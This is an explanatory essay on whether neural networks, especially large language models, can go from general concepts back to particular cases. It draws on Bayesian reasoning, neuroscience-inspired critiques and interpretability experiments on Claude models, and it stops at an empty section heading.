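# Can deep networks reason back from abstractions to concrete instances?

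## What going up to a concept and back down to a case means in a network

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Numbers enter at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer below, and an answer comes out at the top. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the answers fit the examples. After training on enough labelled photographs of birds, a network can label a bird that was in none of them. Abstraction is this upward step of forming a general concept or rule from particular cases. Instantiation is the step back down, from a general concept or rule to a particular case or memory.

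Few researchers doubt that deep networks form abstractions, but they disagree about whether the networks can reason from a concept back to a concrete case. Some hold that today's networks have no usable way to do this, which limits what they can do. Others hold that networks already do it in their ordinary operation, or that their real weakness is in how they store and retrieve memories.

Going down from a concept to a case is harder to specify than going up, because many inputs lead to the same concept. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that the "spider" neurons in a person's model of the world could respond to the word, to a book about spiders or to a room with spiders in it. The concept leaves out the differences between these inputs, so getting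 back to a specific case requires adding detail, either from a memory of one particular spider or from enough general knowledge of spiders to make one up.

### How a language model reads and writes

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain the usual way of choosing tokens with the example string abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so a new symbol, d, replaces it and the string becomes dcddc. Now dc is the most frequent pair, and replacing it with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight. On real text the same procedure turns most common words into single tokens. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the model details in *LLMs are not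 stochastic parrots* (2026), and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers, in this case 5,120 of them.

The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Theirs had six layers on the writing side. The six open models examined in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, and it compares the query at one position with the keys at the others. A good match gives a large weight, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V,

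attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it.

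A model trained to predict the next token must not see that token in advance, so most current language models use a causal mask. *LLM2IR* (2026) describes how the mask replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Throughout the model, information can therefore pass only from earlier positions to later ones. In the sentence "The garden held a bird," the vector at "bird" can draw on "garden", but not the reverse. The mask also makes training efficient, because a passage of n tokens yields n − 1 prediction exercises in one pass.

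### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in context

A language model can draw on knowledge stored in its weights during training and on its context, the text it is currently reading. Qwen3-32B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and has about 32 billion weights, or over a thousand tokens per weight, so the weights cannot hold all that text word for word. Using information in the context requires no further training, and the model can attend to it as it was written. Contexts can now be long. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that takes in a million tokens at once.

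*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle." A language model can readily answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in its context. If it met the sentence only in training, it may fail to answer the same question, although it can still say whom Plato taught.

### Four meanings of "reasoning backwards"

To answer the Plato question, a model has to recall a fact in reverse. It learned a link from A to B and now has to get from B to A. Researchers call the failure to do this the reversal curse. The question has only one right answer, and the model can't work it out from general knowledge about teachers and pupils.

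Producing a valid instance of a concept is a different task. Someone who asks for a sonnet will accept any poem with the right number of lines and a proper rhyme scheme. The writer needs to know the rule and what sonnets usually look like, but doesn't need to remember any existing sonnet.

Working back from a goal means choosing a later target first and shaping the earlier steps to reach it. For example, a poet may decide to end a line on "time" before writing the words that lead up to it.

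Letting higher layers change lower ones is a matter of wiring. In a standard transformer each layer takes its input from the layer below, so nothing that layer 60 computes can alter layer 5 within the same forward pass. Later positions do not get around this. There, layer 5 can look back along the text, but only at what layer 4 made of the earlier words. A conclusion reached at the top gets back to the bottom only as a written token, at the start of the next pass. (Training does send error signals down through the layers. Those change the weights for future use and leave the current reading as it was.)

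A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A route planner that searches back from the destination works from a goal, but it has no learned concepts or layers. A network with rich feedback between its layers cannot draw a bird if it was trained only to name them. A model may also show an ability in one setting but not in another, as the Plato example shows. Evidence that models plan a rhyme in advance is therefore weak evidence that they can recall a fact in reverse, and a model that lacks feedback connections may still be able to produce instances.

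### Why one direction does not contain the other

Recall, instance-making and work from a goal do share a mathematical form. Each asks for a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, with the given and the wanted swapped round from the order in which the model learned them. A small example shows what the swap requires. Suppose someone remembers 100 scenes, each with one animal in one place:

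| | Garden | Lake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Fish | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 45 garden scenes, 40 have a bird, so p(bird given garden) = 40/45 = 0.89. Of the 50 bird scenes, 40 are in a garden, so p(garden given bird) = 40/50 = 0.80. The two probabilities differ because the same 40 scenes are divided by different totals.

Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

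p(garden given bird) = p(bird given garden) × p(garden) / p(bird).

The numerator is 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.40. The denominator is the total probability of a bird. Gardens contribute the same 0.40, and lakes contribute p(bird given lake) × p(lake) = 0.18 × 0.55 = 0.10, for a total of 0.50. Dividing 0.40 by 0.50 gives 0.80, which matches the table.

A perfectly trained network that takes in a place and predicts the animal outputs 0.89 for a bird in a garden and 0.18 for a bird at a lake. Its output doesn't include the share of scenes set in gardens, 0.45, because it never had to predict the place. A second set of memories could have the same habits in each place but only 10 gardens in every 100 scenes. The same network would fit it perfectly, yet p(garden given bird) would now be 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.164), or about 0.35. Fitting a network to one conditional therefore doesn't give it the other, since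 the reverse answer also depends on how common each place is, and that can't be determined from the network alone.

The same omission causes trouble in practice. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover questions from their answers, using a language model trained to answer factual questions. Searching for the text that made the answer most probable returned near-gibberish, which often made the answer more probable than the real question did. The search had left out p(question), the chance that anyone would write that text. Adding this factor was necessary but not sufficient. Methods that climbed towards the best-scoring string still produced unreadable text when they started from random tokens, while a slower method that repeatedly proposed small edits and accepted or rejected them found readable questions.

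### What the chain rule gives a language model, and at what price

An autoregressive model is better placed than the place-to-animal network, because it predicts every token in turn, including the early ones. It factorises the probability of a text by the chain rule:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × … × p(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If each scene is a two-word text such as "garden bird", the model learns p(garden) = 0.45 for the first word and p(bird given garden) = 0.89 for the second. Their product, 0.40, is the probability of "garden bird". Training pushes the model towards these probabilities by penalising it whenever it gives the actual next token a low probability.

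The joint distribution gives the probability of every possible text, and it determines every conditional probability. For example, p(garden given bird) is the probability of "garden bird" divided by the total probability of all texts that end in "bird", which is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. Factorising the same text from the end gives the same joint probability, 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. So in principle a perfect next-word predictor contains the answer to every reversed question about its texts.

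The sum in the denominator had only two terms here, but it is hard to compute when there are many. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) do the calculation for one hidden token in the middle of a prompt, which requires summing over the whole vocabulary. For Qwen3-32B, that means 151,936 candidate texts, and two hidden tokens would mean about 23 billion. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in "love". Calculating it directly requires a sum over every possible text of that length, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with the length.

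A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration in particular cases, but probably not in general. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct a model that writes m random bits, then stops immediately if the bits solve a given logic puzzle and one symbol later if they don't. Every next-token probability in this model is quick to compute. But the probability that the text stops at the earlier point equals the number of solutions to the puzzle divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it would reveal the number of solutions, and nobody knows an efficient general method for counting them. Fixing the start of a text is easy because the model continues from there, but fixing its end, or filling a blank so that it fits what follows, can be intractable. This is a worst-case result about exact answers, and Pachet and Roy acknowledge that language models do write rhymes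 and fill gaps, by approximation or because their developers trained them for the task.

The difficulty of the reverse direction also depends on the material. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of identical networks from scratch, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. On strings that listed two prime numbers and then their product, the forward network learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward network had to factorise, and it extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. On ordinary text, the backward direction was almost as learnable as the forward one, with an average prediction error 0.76 per cent higher in English and 2.65 per cent higher in French.

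But learning the reverse direction took a second network. A pair of one-way models does not amount to what Marblestone calls omnidirectional inference, the ability to predict any part of a situation from any other part, chosen at the moment of use. Even when a single network outputs probabilities in both directions, they can disagree. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) uses one such model to score how well an action accounts for the task behind it. Its theory has to assume that the forward and reverse probabilities obey Bayes' rule, which the paper describes as an idealisation.

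## The view that current networks lack a usable downward path

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out an early version of this view in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. He suspected that larger transformers could never reach general intelligence, because the brain carries out a kind of search that a transformer only imitates. He had very low confidence in the argument and almost deleted it instead of posting it, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with all of it. One part still appears in his later work, though, and other researchers have made related criticisms from different starting points.

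### A search for the explanation that fits

Byrnes pictures the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, as a large collection of generative models. Each model is a piece of knowledge that predicts what else should be true if a certain thing is present. The model for "bird", for example, weakly predicts that the thing is flying. Models can combine if their predictions are compatible, so "purple" can combine with "jar" but "stationary" can't combine with "dancing". To make sense of some evidence, the brain searches for the combination of models that fits it best. This is usually called analysis by synthesis.

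Suppose a friend mentions that he has a banana blanket. A listener who has never heard the phrase spends a couple of seconds searching for something that fits both the words and everything else she knows. She probably pictures a blanket with bananas printed on it. A blanket made of banana peel is less likely, and perhaps the friend is being silly. Her search is a case of instantiation because it starts from two general concepts and ends at one particular object. Byrnes thinks people plan the same way. Someone who wants to fit a book into a nearly full bag starts from the desired result and searches for a way to slide the book in without ripping the bag or squashing what is already there.

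Byrnes's simplest technical example was a system for reading handwritten digits. An ordinary network learns to go from the pixels to the name of the digit. This system instead had a generative model for each of the ten digits. It calculated how well a new image fit each model and picked the best fit, which is Bayes' rule with ten possible causes. This works for digits, but things in the world combine in too many ways for each to have a separate model, and he acknowledged that a brain would also need an efficient way to search the combinations.

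Searching for longer can bring a better answer. For example, a person may stare at a photograph for a minute before seeing a camouflaged animal. Byrnes also argued that the forward direction is easier to learn. It is fairly simple to work out what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but much harder to tell from a theorem how its proof begins. He thought the only practical way to train a network to answer such reverse questions immediately would be to run a good forward model many times and train the network on the results.

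The prime-number experiment in the previous section fits this claim, but the same study found little difference between the two directions in ordinary text. Byrnes's point is therefore stronger for proofs and inventions than for everyday language.

Byrnes believed that GPT-3 had captured human-like concepts and could search through them and combine them. He guessed that each layer of a transformer approximates one round of the brain's search, in which related models exchange predictions and adjust to one another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it gets at most 96 rounds before it has to produce a token, whether or not it has found a good fit. On this account, a transformer can get from "banana blanket" to a plausible blanket, but it can't keep searching within that pass if the first attempt fails. Byrnes also expected it to be poor at learning new concepts permanently, because changing the weights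 takes so many examples.

### Choosing the question at the moment of use

Adam Marblestone focuses more on which questions a network can answer than on how long it can search. In December 2025 he suggested to Patel that each area of the cortex might perform omnidirectional inference on its own inputs, predicting any of them from any others. The area would clamp some variables, holding them at chosen values, and sample the others according to their probability given those values.

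With the 100 remembered scenes from the previous section, such a system could clamp the animal to "bird" and sample the place, or clamp the place to "garden" and sample the animal. Both answers would come from the same scenes, and nobody would have to decide in advance which variable to predict.

Marblestone's example was the sentence "the quick brown fox blank blank the lazy dog". A person fills the gap easily, but a language model predicts from left to right, and some of the evidence comes after the gap. He granted that a model can learn to fill gaps by treating the whole sentence as context and writing the missing words afterwards, but he argued that it has to learn this as an extra skill.

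The example illustrates a distinction between two ways of finding the cause of an observation. One is to propose a possible cause, check how well it explains the observation, and repeat until a good one turns up. This can handle a new question but takes many samples, and therefore time. The other, amortised inference, trains a network to give in a single pass the answer such a search would reach. The network is fast, but Marblestone argued that it handles only the kinds of question it was trained on, so a network that learned to fill a blank in the centre could not predict what fills a blank on the left.

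A count shows how much this could leave out. Take ten variables. In any question, each one may be clamped, asked about or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Removing the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in which nothing is asked about leaves 58,025 possible questions. Training a network to predict the ten in a fixed order covers ten of them. The count overstates the problem if a network can generalise from the blanks it has practised to others, and Patel asked why developers could not simply remove the causal mask and train a model to predict every token from every other. Marblestone replied that this "may be the way" but that it wasn't clear to him. (Masked training is a version of this remedy, and experiments have since tested it.)

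Omnidirectional inference would also let a system work back from a goal. If its model of the world includes its own plans and rewards, the system can clamp the reward to a high value and sample plans that would have led to it. Marblestone said that a sufficiently general predictor would be able to plan this way with nothing added.

He offered omnidirectional inference only as one possibility for how the brain works. He said that nobody knows what the cortex learns to predict or by what rule, and that it might use a crude version of the method used to train artificial networks. He also raised a difficulty for his proposal. People recognise what they see within milliseconds, which seems to leave little time for sampling, so the brain must amortise much of its inference too. If so, brains and networks may differ less in kind than in how many questions each can answer without new training.

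### Search without the details

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks intelligent systems should find answers by search. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "there's no search in a pure LLM", meaning a large language model that only writes one token after another. Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He considers this a very primitive kind of search, and thinks systems should search among abstract representations instead of strings of words.

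His preferred description uses an energy function, which assigns a number to every combination of variables. The number is low for combinations that go together and high for those that don't. With x for what is known and y for what is wanted, the answer is

y* = the y that makes E(x, y) smallest.

E doesn't specify that x is the question and y is the answer, so a system could hold y fixed and search for x with the same function. Marblestone mentioned energy-based models for this reason and described his own remarks as extremely similar to what LeCun would say. But searching with an energy function can still take a lot of computation. LeCun points out that most interesting search problems are intractable, and gives the example of finding the shortest route through many cities.

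LeCun also proposes that a network predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the raw data. A language model can give a probability for every token because the vocabulary is finite, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains countless details that the earlier frames do not determine. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the input into an abstract representation, and another part predicts the representation of what comes next. The two are trained together so that the encoder keeps as much information as it can while dropping unpredictable details. The main danger is collapse, where the encoder produces the same output for every input and prediction becomes trivial.

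He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without using the position and speed of every molecule. If a model of this kind also took actions as input, a system could specify a desired outcome and use the model to search for actions that lead to it.

LeCun and Byrnes therefore agree about search but want different things from the downward path. Byrnes's listener ends up with a particular blanket in mind. JEPA is designed to discard the detail she would need to picture it, and LeCun stresses that it is not a generative architecture. He argues that language models plan badly, but not that they are bad at turning a concept into a concrete example. On that narrower task, a system that generates every word or pixel may even have the advantage.

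### What the brain's wiring suggests

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the neuroscience behind these proposals. Wherever one area of the neocortex sends signals up to another, the higher area sends connections back. In the 1990s, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a theory called predictive coding, in which the downward connections carry predictions of the lower area's activity and the upward ones carry the errors in those predictions. The errors quickly correct the brain's current estimate of the outside world and more slowly change the strength of the connections.

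Each level combines the prediction from above with the evidence from below and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. If both have normally distributed errors, the combined estimate is

(prediction / variance of prediction + evidence / variance of evidence) ÷ (1 / variance of prediction + 1 / variance of evidence).

Suppose a higher area predicts a brightness of 10, with a variance of 4, and the signal from the eye is 16, with a variance of 1. The estimate is 14.8, close to the signal. In fog the variance of the signal might rise to 16, and the estimate would then fall to 11.2, close to the prediction. What the higher level expects thus changes what the lower level represents, during the same act of seeing. A standard transformer has no such route within a forward pass. (Engineers have built networks that do, and how well those work is a separate question.)

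Several findings fit the theory. Researchers have recorded neurons in visual and auditory cortex that seem to encode predictions or prediction errors. In one study of face-processing regions, images that produced a large early response in higher areas later produced reduced activity in lower ones, as if a prediction from the higher areas had cancelled part of the signal. Experiments have also found that imagining something uses the same areas as seeing it, so the brain can evidently activate perceptual areas from memory. That overlap doesn't show the order in which the areas become active, or whether recall reverses the steps of perception.

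Rao and colleagues think that language models are trained, like the brain, to predict upcoming input, but lack three other parts of the theory, one of which is action. A language model can write that an avocado is soft without having pressed one, so its grasp of softness comes from associations between words. Rao and colleagues propose separate networks for predicting the world and for choosing what to do in it.

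Another missing part is a hierarchy in which higher levels set up lower ones, and this part is the most directly relevant to the downward path. In their model, an abstract state such as "going to the grocery store" generates a starting point for the level below and the rules that level will follow for a while. The lower level then runs through its own steps, such as walking to the door and opening it, until it finishes or meets an error it can't resolve, and control returns to the level above. The same knowledge can be used in many plans, since a trip to work also begins with getting to the door.

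The last is episodic memory, a store of specific experiences. In the brain, this depends on the hippocampus, which sits at the top of the cortical hierarchy and can replay old episodes, or new combinations of their parts, to train the cortex during rest. A language model has its context window, but Rao and colleagues describe that as a flat buffer, and models often fail to retrieve information from the middle of it. They want a system that selects which episodes to save, perhaps by how surprising they were.

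This diagnosis of language models is suggestive rather than established. Rao and colleagues propose the full architecture in a perspective article, without testing it against a language model, and they present the gains in efficiency and generalisation as a hypothesis. Earlier versions of their model have handled navigation and the division of objects into parts. They also acknowledge that ordinary transformers can develop hierarchical structure in training without anyone building it in.

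The brain doesn't yet provide a design to copy either. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says of the human cortex that "nobody knows how it works", though he calls it an existence proof that a much better learning algorithm is possible. Dozens of theories disagree about what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys. He also states his belief that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but doesn't argue for it there. Marblestone notes in the magazine Asterisk that many AI researchers expect the opposite. They think a large enough model may store so much knowledge and predict so well that it needs neither continual learning nor a world model built into its design.

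### Attention, written notes and the weights

Readers of Byrnes's 2020 argument objected that he had underrated the transformer. In older networks, each layer multiplies its input by weights that stay fixed after training. A transformer's attention also multiplies parts of the input by one another, so the text determines how information flows. One commenter thought this might explain how GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Byrnes agreed that attention widened the range of possible calculations but did not see why it should count as learning.

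He also weakened his claim that deep networks in general could carry out some computations, such as the tree search used by game-playing programs, only extremely inefficiently. After a commenter pointed to networks that perform a tree search themselves, he claimed only that any particular architecture will handle some computations badly. This weaker claim is enough to support his doubts about transformers, but it leaves open how much a modest change to the architecture might fix.

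The longest-lasting objection was that models can reason in writing. GPT-3 sometimes got a question right only when its prompt encouraged it to work through the problem in writing, which today's reasoning models do routinely. Writing gets around the limit on depth because a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 96,000 layers in sequence, and each token can depend on conclusions that the top layers reached earlier. Patel suggested to Marblestone that such a model is in effect sampling again, since it proposes an approach, finds that it fails, and tries another.

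But the link between one pass and the next is narrow. A token from Qwen3-32B's vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector behind it has thousands of numbers. Byrnes answered in 2020 that a model might develop an idea, write it down and then need 30 layers of the next pass just to recover it, leaving too few to build on it. A commenter asked why the remaining 66 layers, or the layers of a much larger model, would not be enough. Byrnes accepted that more layers would allow more steps. But he said a new invention might depend on 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already understands others. He thought these insights would have to enter the weights before a model could build on them.

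Byrnes still holds this position. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra and nothing derived from it, but which has several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject or solve hard problems that the books don't answer. He reasons that a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and the model has to build that whole chain of understanding from scratch in every forward pass. Its own notes don't help, because they only add more textbook material to the context. A human student with the same books and a notepad would succeed after some weeks or months, since her brain changes as she reads.

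A commenter replied that a model could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, so that it would understand the idea quickly in later passes. Byrnes pointed out that textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, might teach it to write better ones for its own use and to detect when an explanation had failed. The two disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors, in one forward pass, to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. Byrnes says nobody has tested this.

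Byrnes instead offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. Both would also be true if models simply did better on material they had seen more often. The thought experiment is also about acquiring a concept, which is the upward direction. Even if Byrnes is right about it, a model could still be good at producing instances of concepts it has already learned.

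Developers are looking for ways to move knowledge from the context into the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights to bring its predictions at each step closer to the teacher's. The model should then be able to do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with it. Byrnes allows that a system built along these lines might work, but says the learning would then come from the program that gathers data and updates the weights, not from a model that had learned to imitate human learners.

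According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Such a solution would answer Byrnes's objection about new concepts but not Marblestone's, because a network can have a fact in its weights and still be unable to use it to answer a question that runs in the reverse direction.

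## The view that transformers already turn concepts into instances

Byrnes, Marblestone and LeCun mostly infer what a transformer must lack from what brains or search algorithms do. Other researchers look inside a transformer while it answers a question. They can now change a single concept in the running model and record how the answer changes, and some of their results suggest that ordinary language models routinely go from general concepts to particular cases. They ran these experiments to learn how language models work and do not claim to have settled whether deep networks can reason from abstractions in general.

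Part of the disagreement comes from the word "down", which can mean toward lower layers or toward more specific content. Within one forward pass of a standard transformer, higher layers cannot affect lower ones. But the pass has to end in a particular word, so if the middle layers represent general concepts, the last layers must turn those concepts back into something specific. This would need no feedback connections.

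### How researchers trace a concept

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one identifiable concept, such as Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labeled features by looking at the passages that activated them.

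For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word. They drew the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects on one another as arrows. To make it readable, they removed features that contributed little and grouped the remaining ones with related meanings.

Where the imitation's activity differs from the original model's, the graph includes an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original's attention weights without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

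### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". Its attribution graph suggests that it does more than recall a memorised sentence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The capital features alone leave open which capital to name, but together with the Texas features they favour "Austin".

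The interventions mostly support this. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the request for a capital largely intact, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the request for a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the later layers must have worked from the substituted California features.

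The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Some substitutions worked only when the researchers added the new features at greater strength, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. Models also get some two-step questions wrong, so the example shows that the two-step route exists but not how reliable it is.

### One concept in three languages

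Lindsey and colleagues next asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness, which led to shared features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word for "large" Claude gave. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

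The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model can therefore recombine a general operation, the thing it applies to and the form of the answer, which is hard to explain if it memorised each answer whole.

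A broader measurement suggests where in the network this happens. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and measured what share of the features active on either version of a paragraph were active on both. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as one would expect if early layers turn words into concepts and late layers turn them back into words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The shared features for "large" still often connect more directly to the English word than to its translations.

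Arithmetic gives a better example of a general rule at work in a specific case than translation, which is an easy test because most languages have a common word for "large". One feature is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature is active when the model fills in the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. The citation contains no mention of addition, and they don't yet know how the model detects that addition is needed.

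These examples are a biased sample, because the researchers published successes and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the examples as existence proofs and say that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. Some interventions were also unnaturally strong. To change "opposite" to "synonym", the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their activity in their original prompt. One important link, from "opposite" to "large", seems to work by changing where the model attends. The graphs cannot trace this, so the method misses part of the step that turns the general operation into a particular answer.

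### A concept that several computations can use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether one internal representation of a concept can serve many later computations. If every kind of question needed its own circuit with its own copy of the concept, a model would have only a large collection of separate routes to particular answers. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

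Their method finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the internal activity that makes the model more likely to write it at some point. At each layer they measured how a small change in the vector there affects the final layer's vectors, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer).

Multiplying a vector from the middle of the network by J estimates how the remaining layers would usually transform it. Converting the result into token scores, as the model does at its last step, gives a ranked list of words. Because J is averaged over many contexts, it removes effects that a concept has only in one particular context.

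The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the top word on the list was "orange" across a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. The instruction had named only a category, and the network had come up with a member of it without writing it down.

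That result needs some caution, because the method can only describe activity with single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the readings by the time it had read the first few. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the shared category rather than recalling 80 separate words. "Orange" might likewise be partly how the method displays "citrus".

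Swapping concepts is a stronger test because it shows whether the model uses the concepts. The researchers measured how much a vector contained of each of two concepts, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model originally completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answered 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

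Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17 per cent. The model apparently identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the representation of "spider" already contained some "8", so that swapping the animals merely swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test of whether different computations read the same representation. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for different facts. The capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, one edit should have changed at most one answer.

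The full test, which used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each, was less clear-cut. Only 76 of the 192 swaps (40 per cent) produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53 per cent). Countries worked best and numbers worst, and most failures involved concepts that the method had barely detected before the swap. In those cases, the method may be missing the model's real representation, or the model may not have a single shared one. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, they argue that transformers rely mainly on which words occur together, and so fail to form consistent representations of the things a text is about.

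Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model doesn't need this shared representation for everything. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

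In a further experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest of these word-like directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at finding answers in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the harshest version of the experiment. It also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. On ordinary text, the altered model sometimes gave a generic continuation where the intact one had inferred something specific, such as the historical setting of a speech. A sonnet is an instance of a general form, so this is some of the most direct evidence that models use general concepts to produce particulars, although the removed directions may have carried other information that a poem needs.

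### How much this answers the critics

These findings count against any claim that concepts enter a transformer but cannot affect its output. Byrnes made a narrower objection, to the limited number of steps in each forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of several steps fitting into one pass. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, their readings showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. They point out that a network without feedback can do the same computation as one with feedback if the computation needs no more steps than the network has layers. They also broadly agree with Byrnes that written tokens are a narrow channel for intermediate results.

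The swaps also partly answer Marblestone, since the model used the same representation of a country to answer several questions, depending on the prompt. But internet text contains many statements about capitals and currencies, so a network that had only learned to answer these common questions in one pass would behave the same way. The experiments don't show that the model could start from any part of a situation and infer any other.

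Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Anthropic has released code for the newer method, and the blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This helps to check the method, but it is weak evidence of how widely the success rates apply.

### Facts that no single example states

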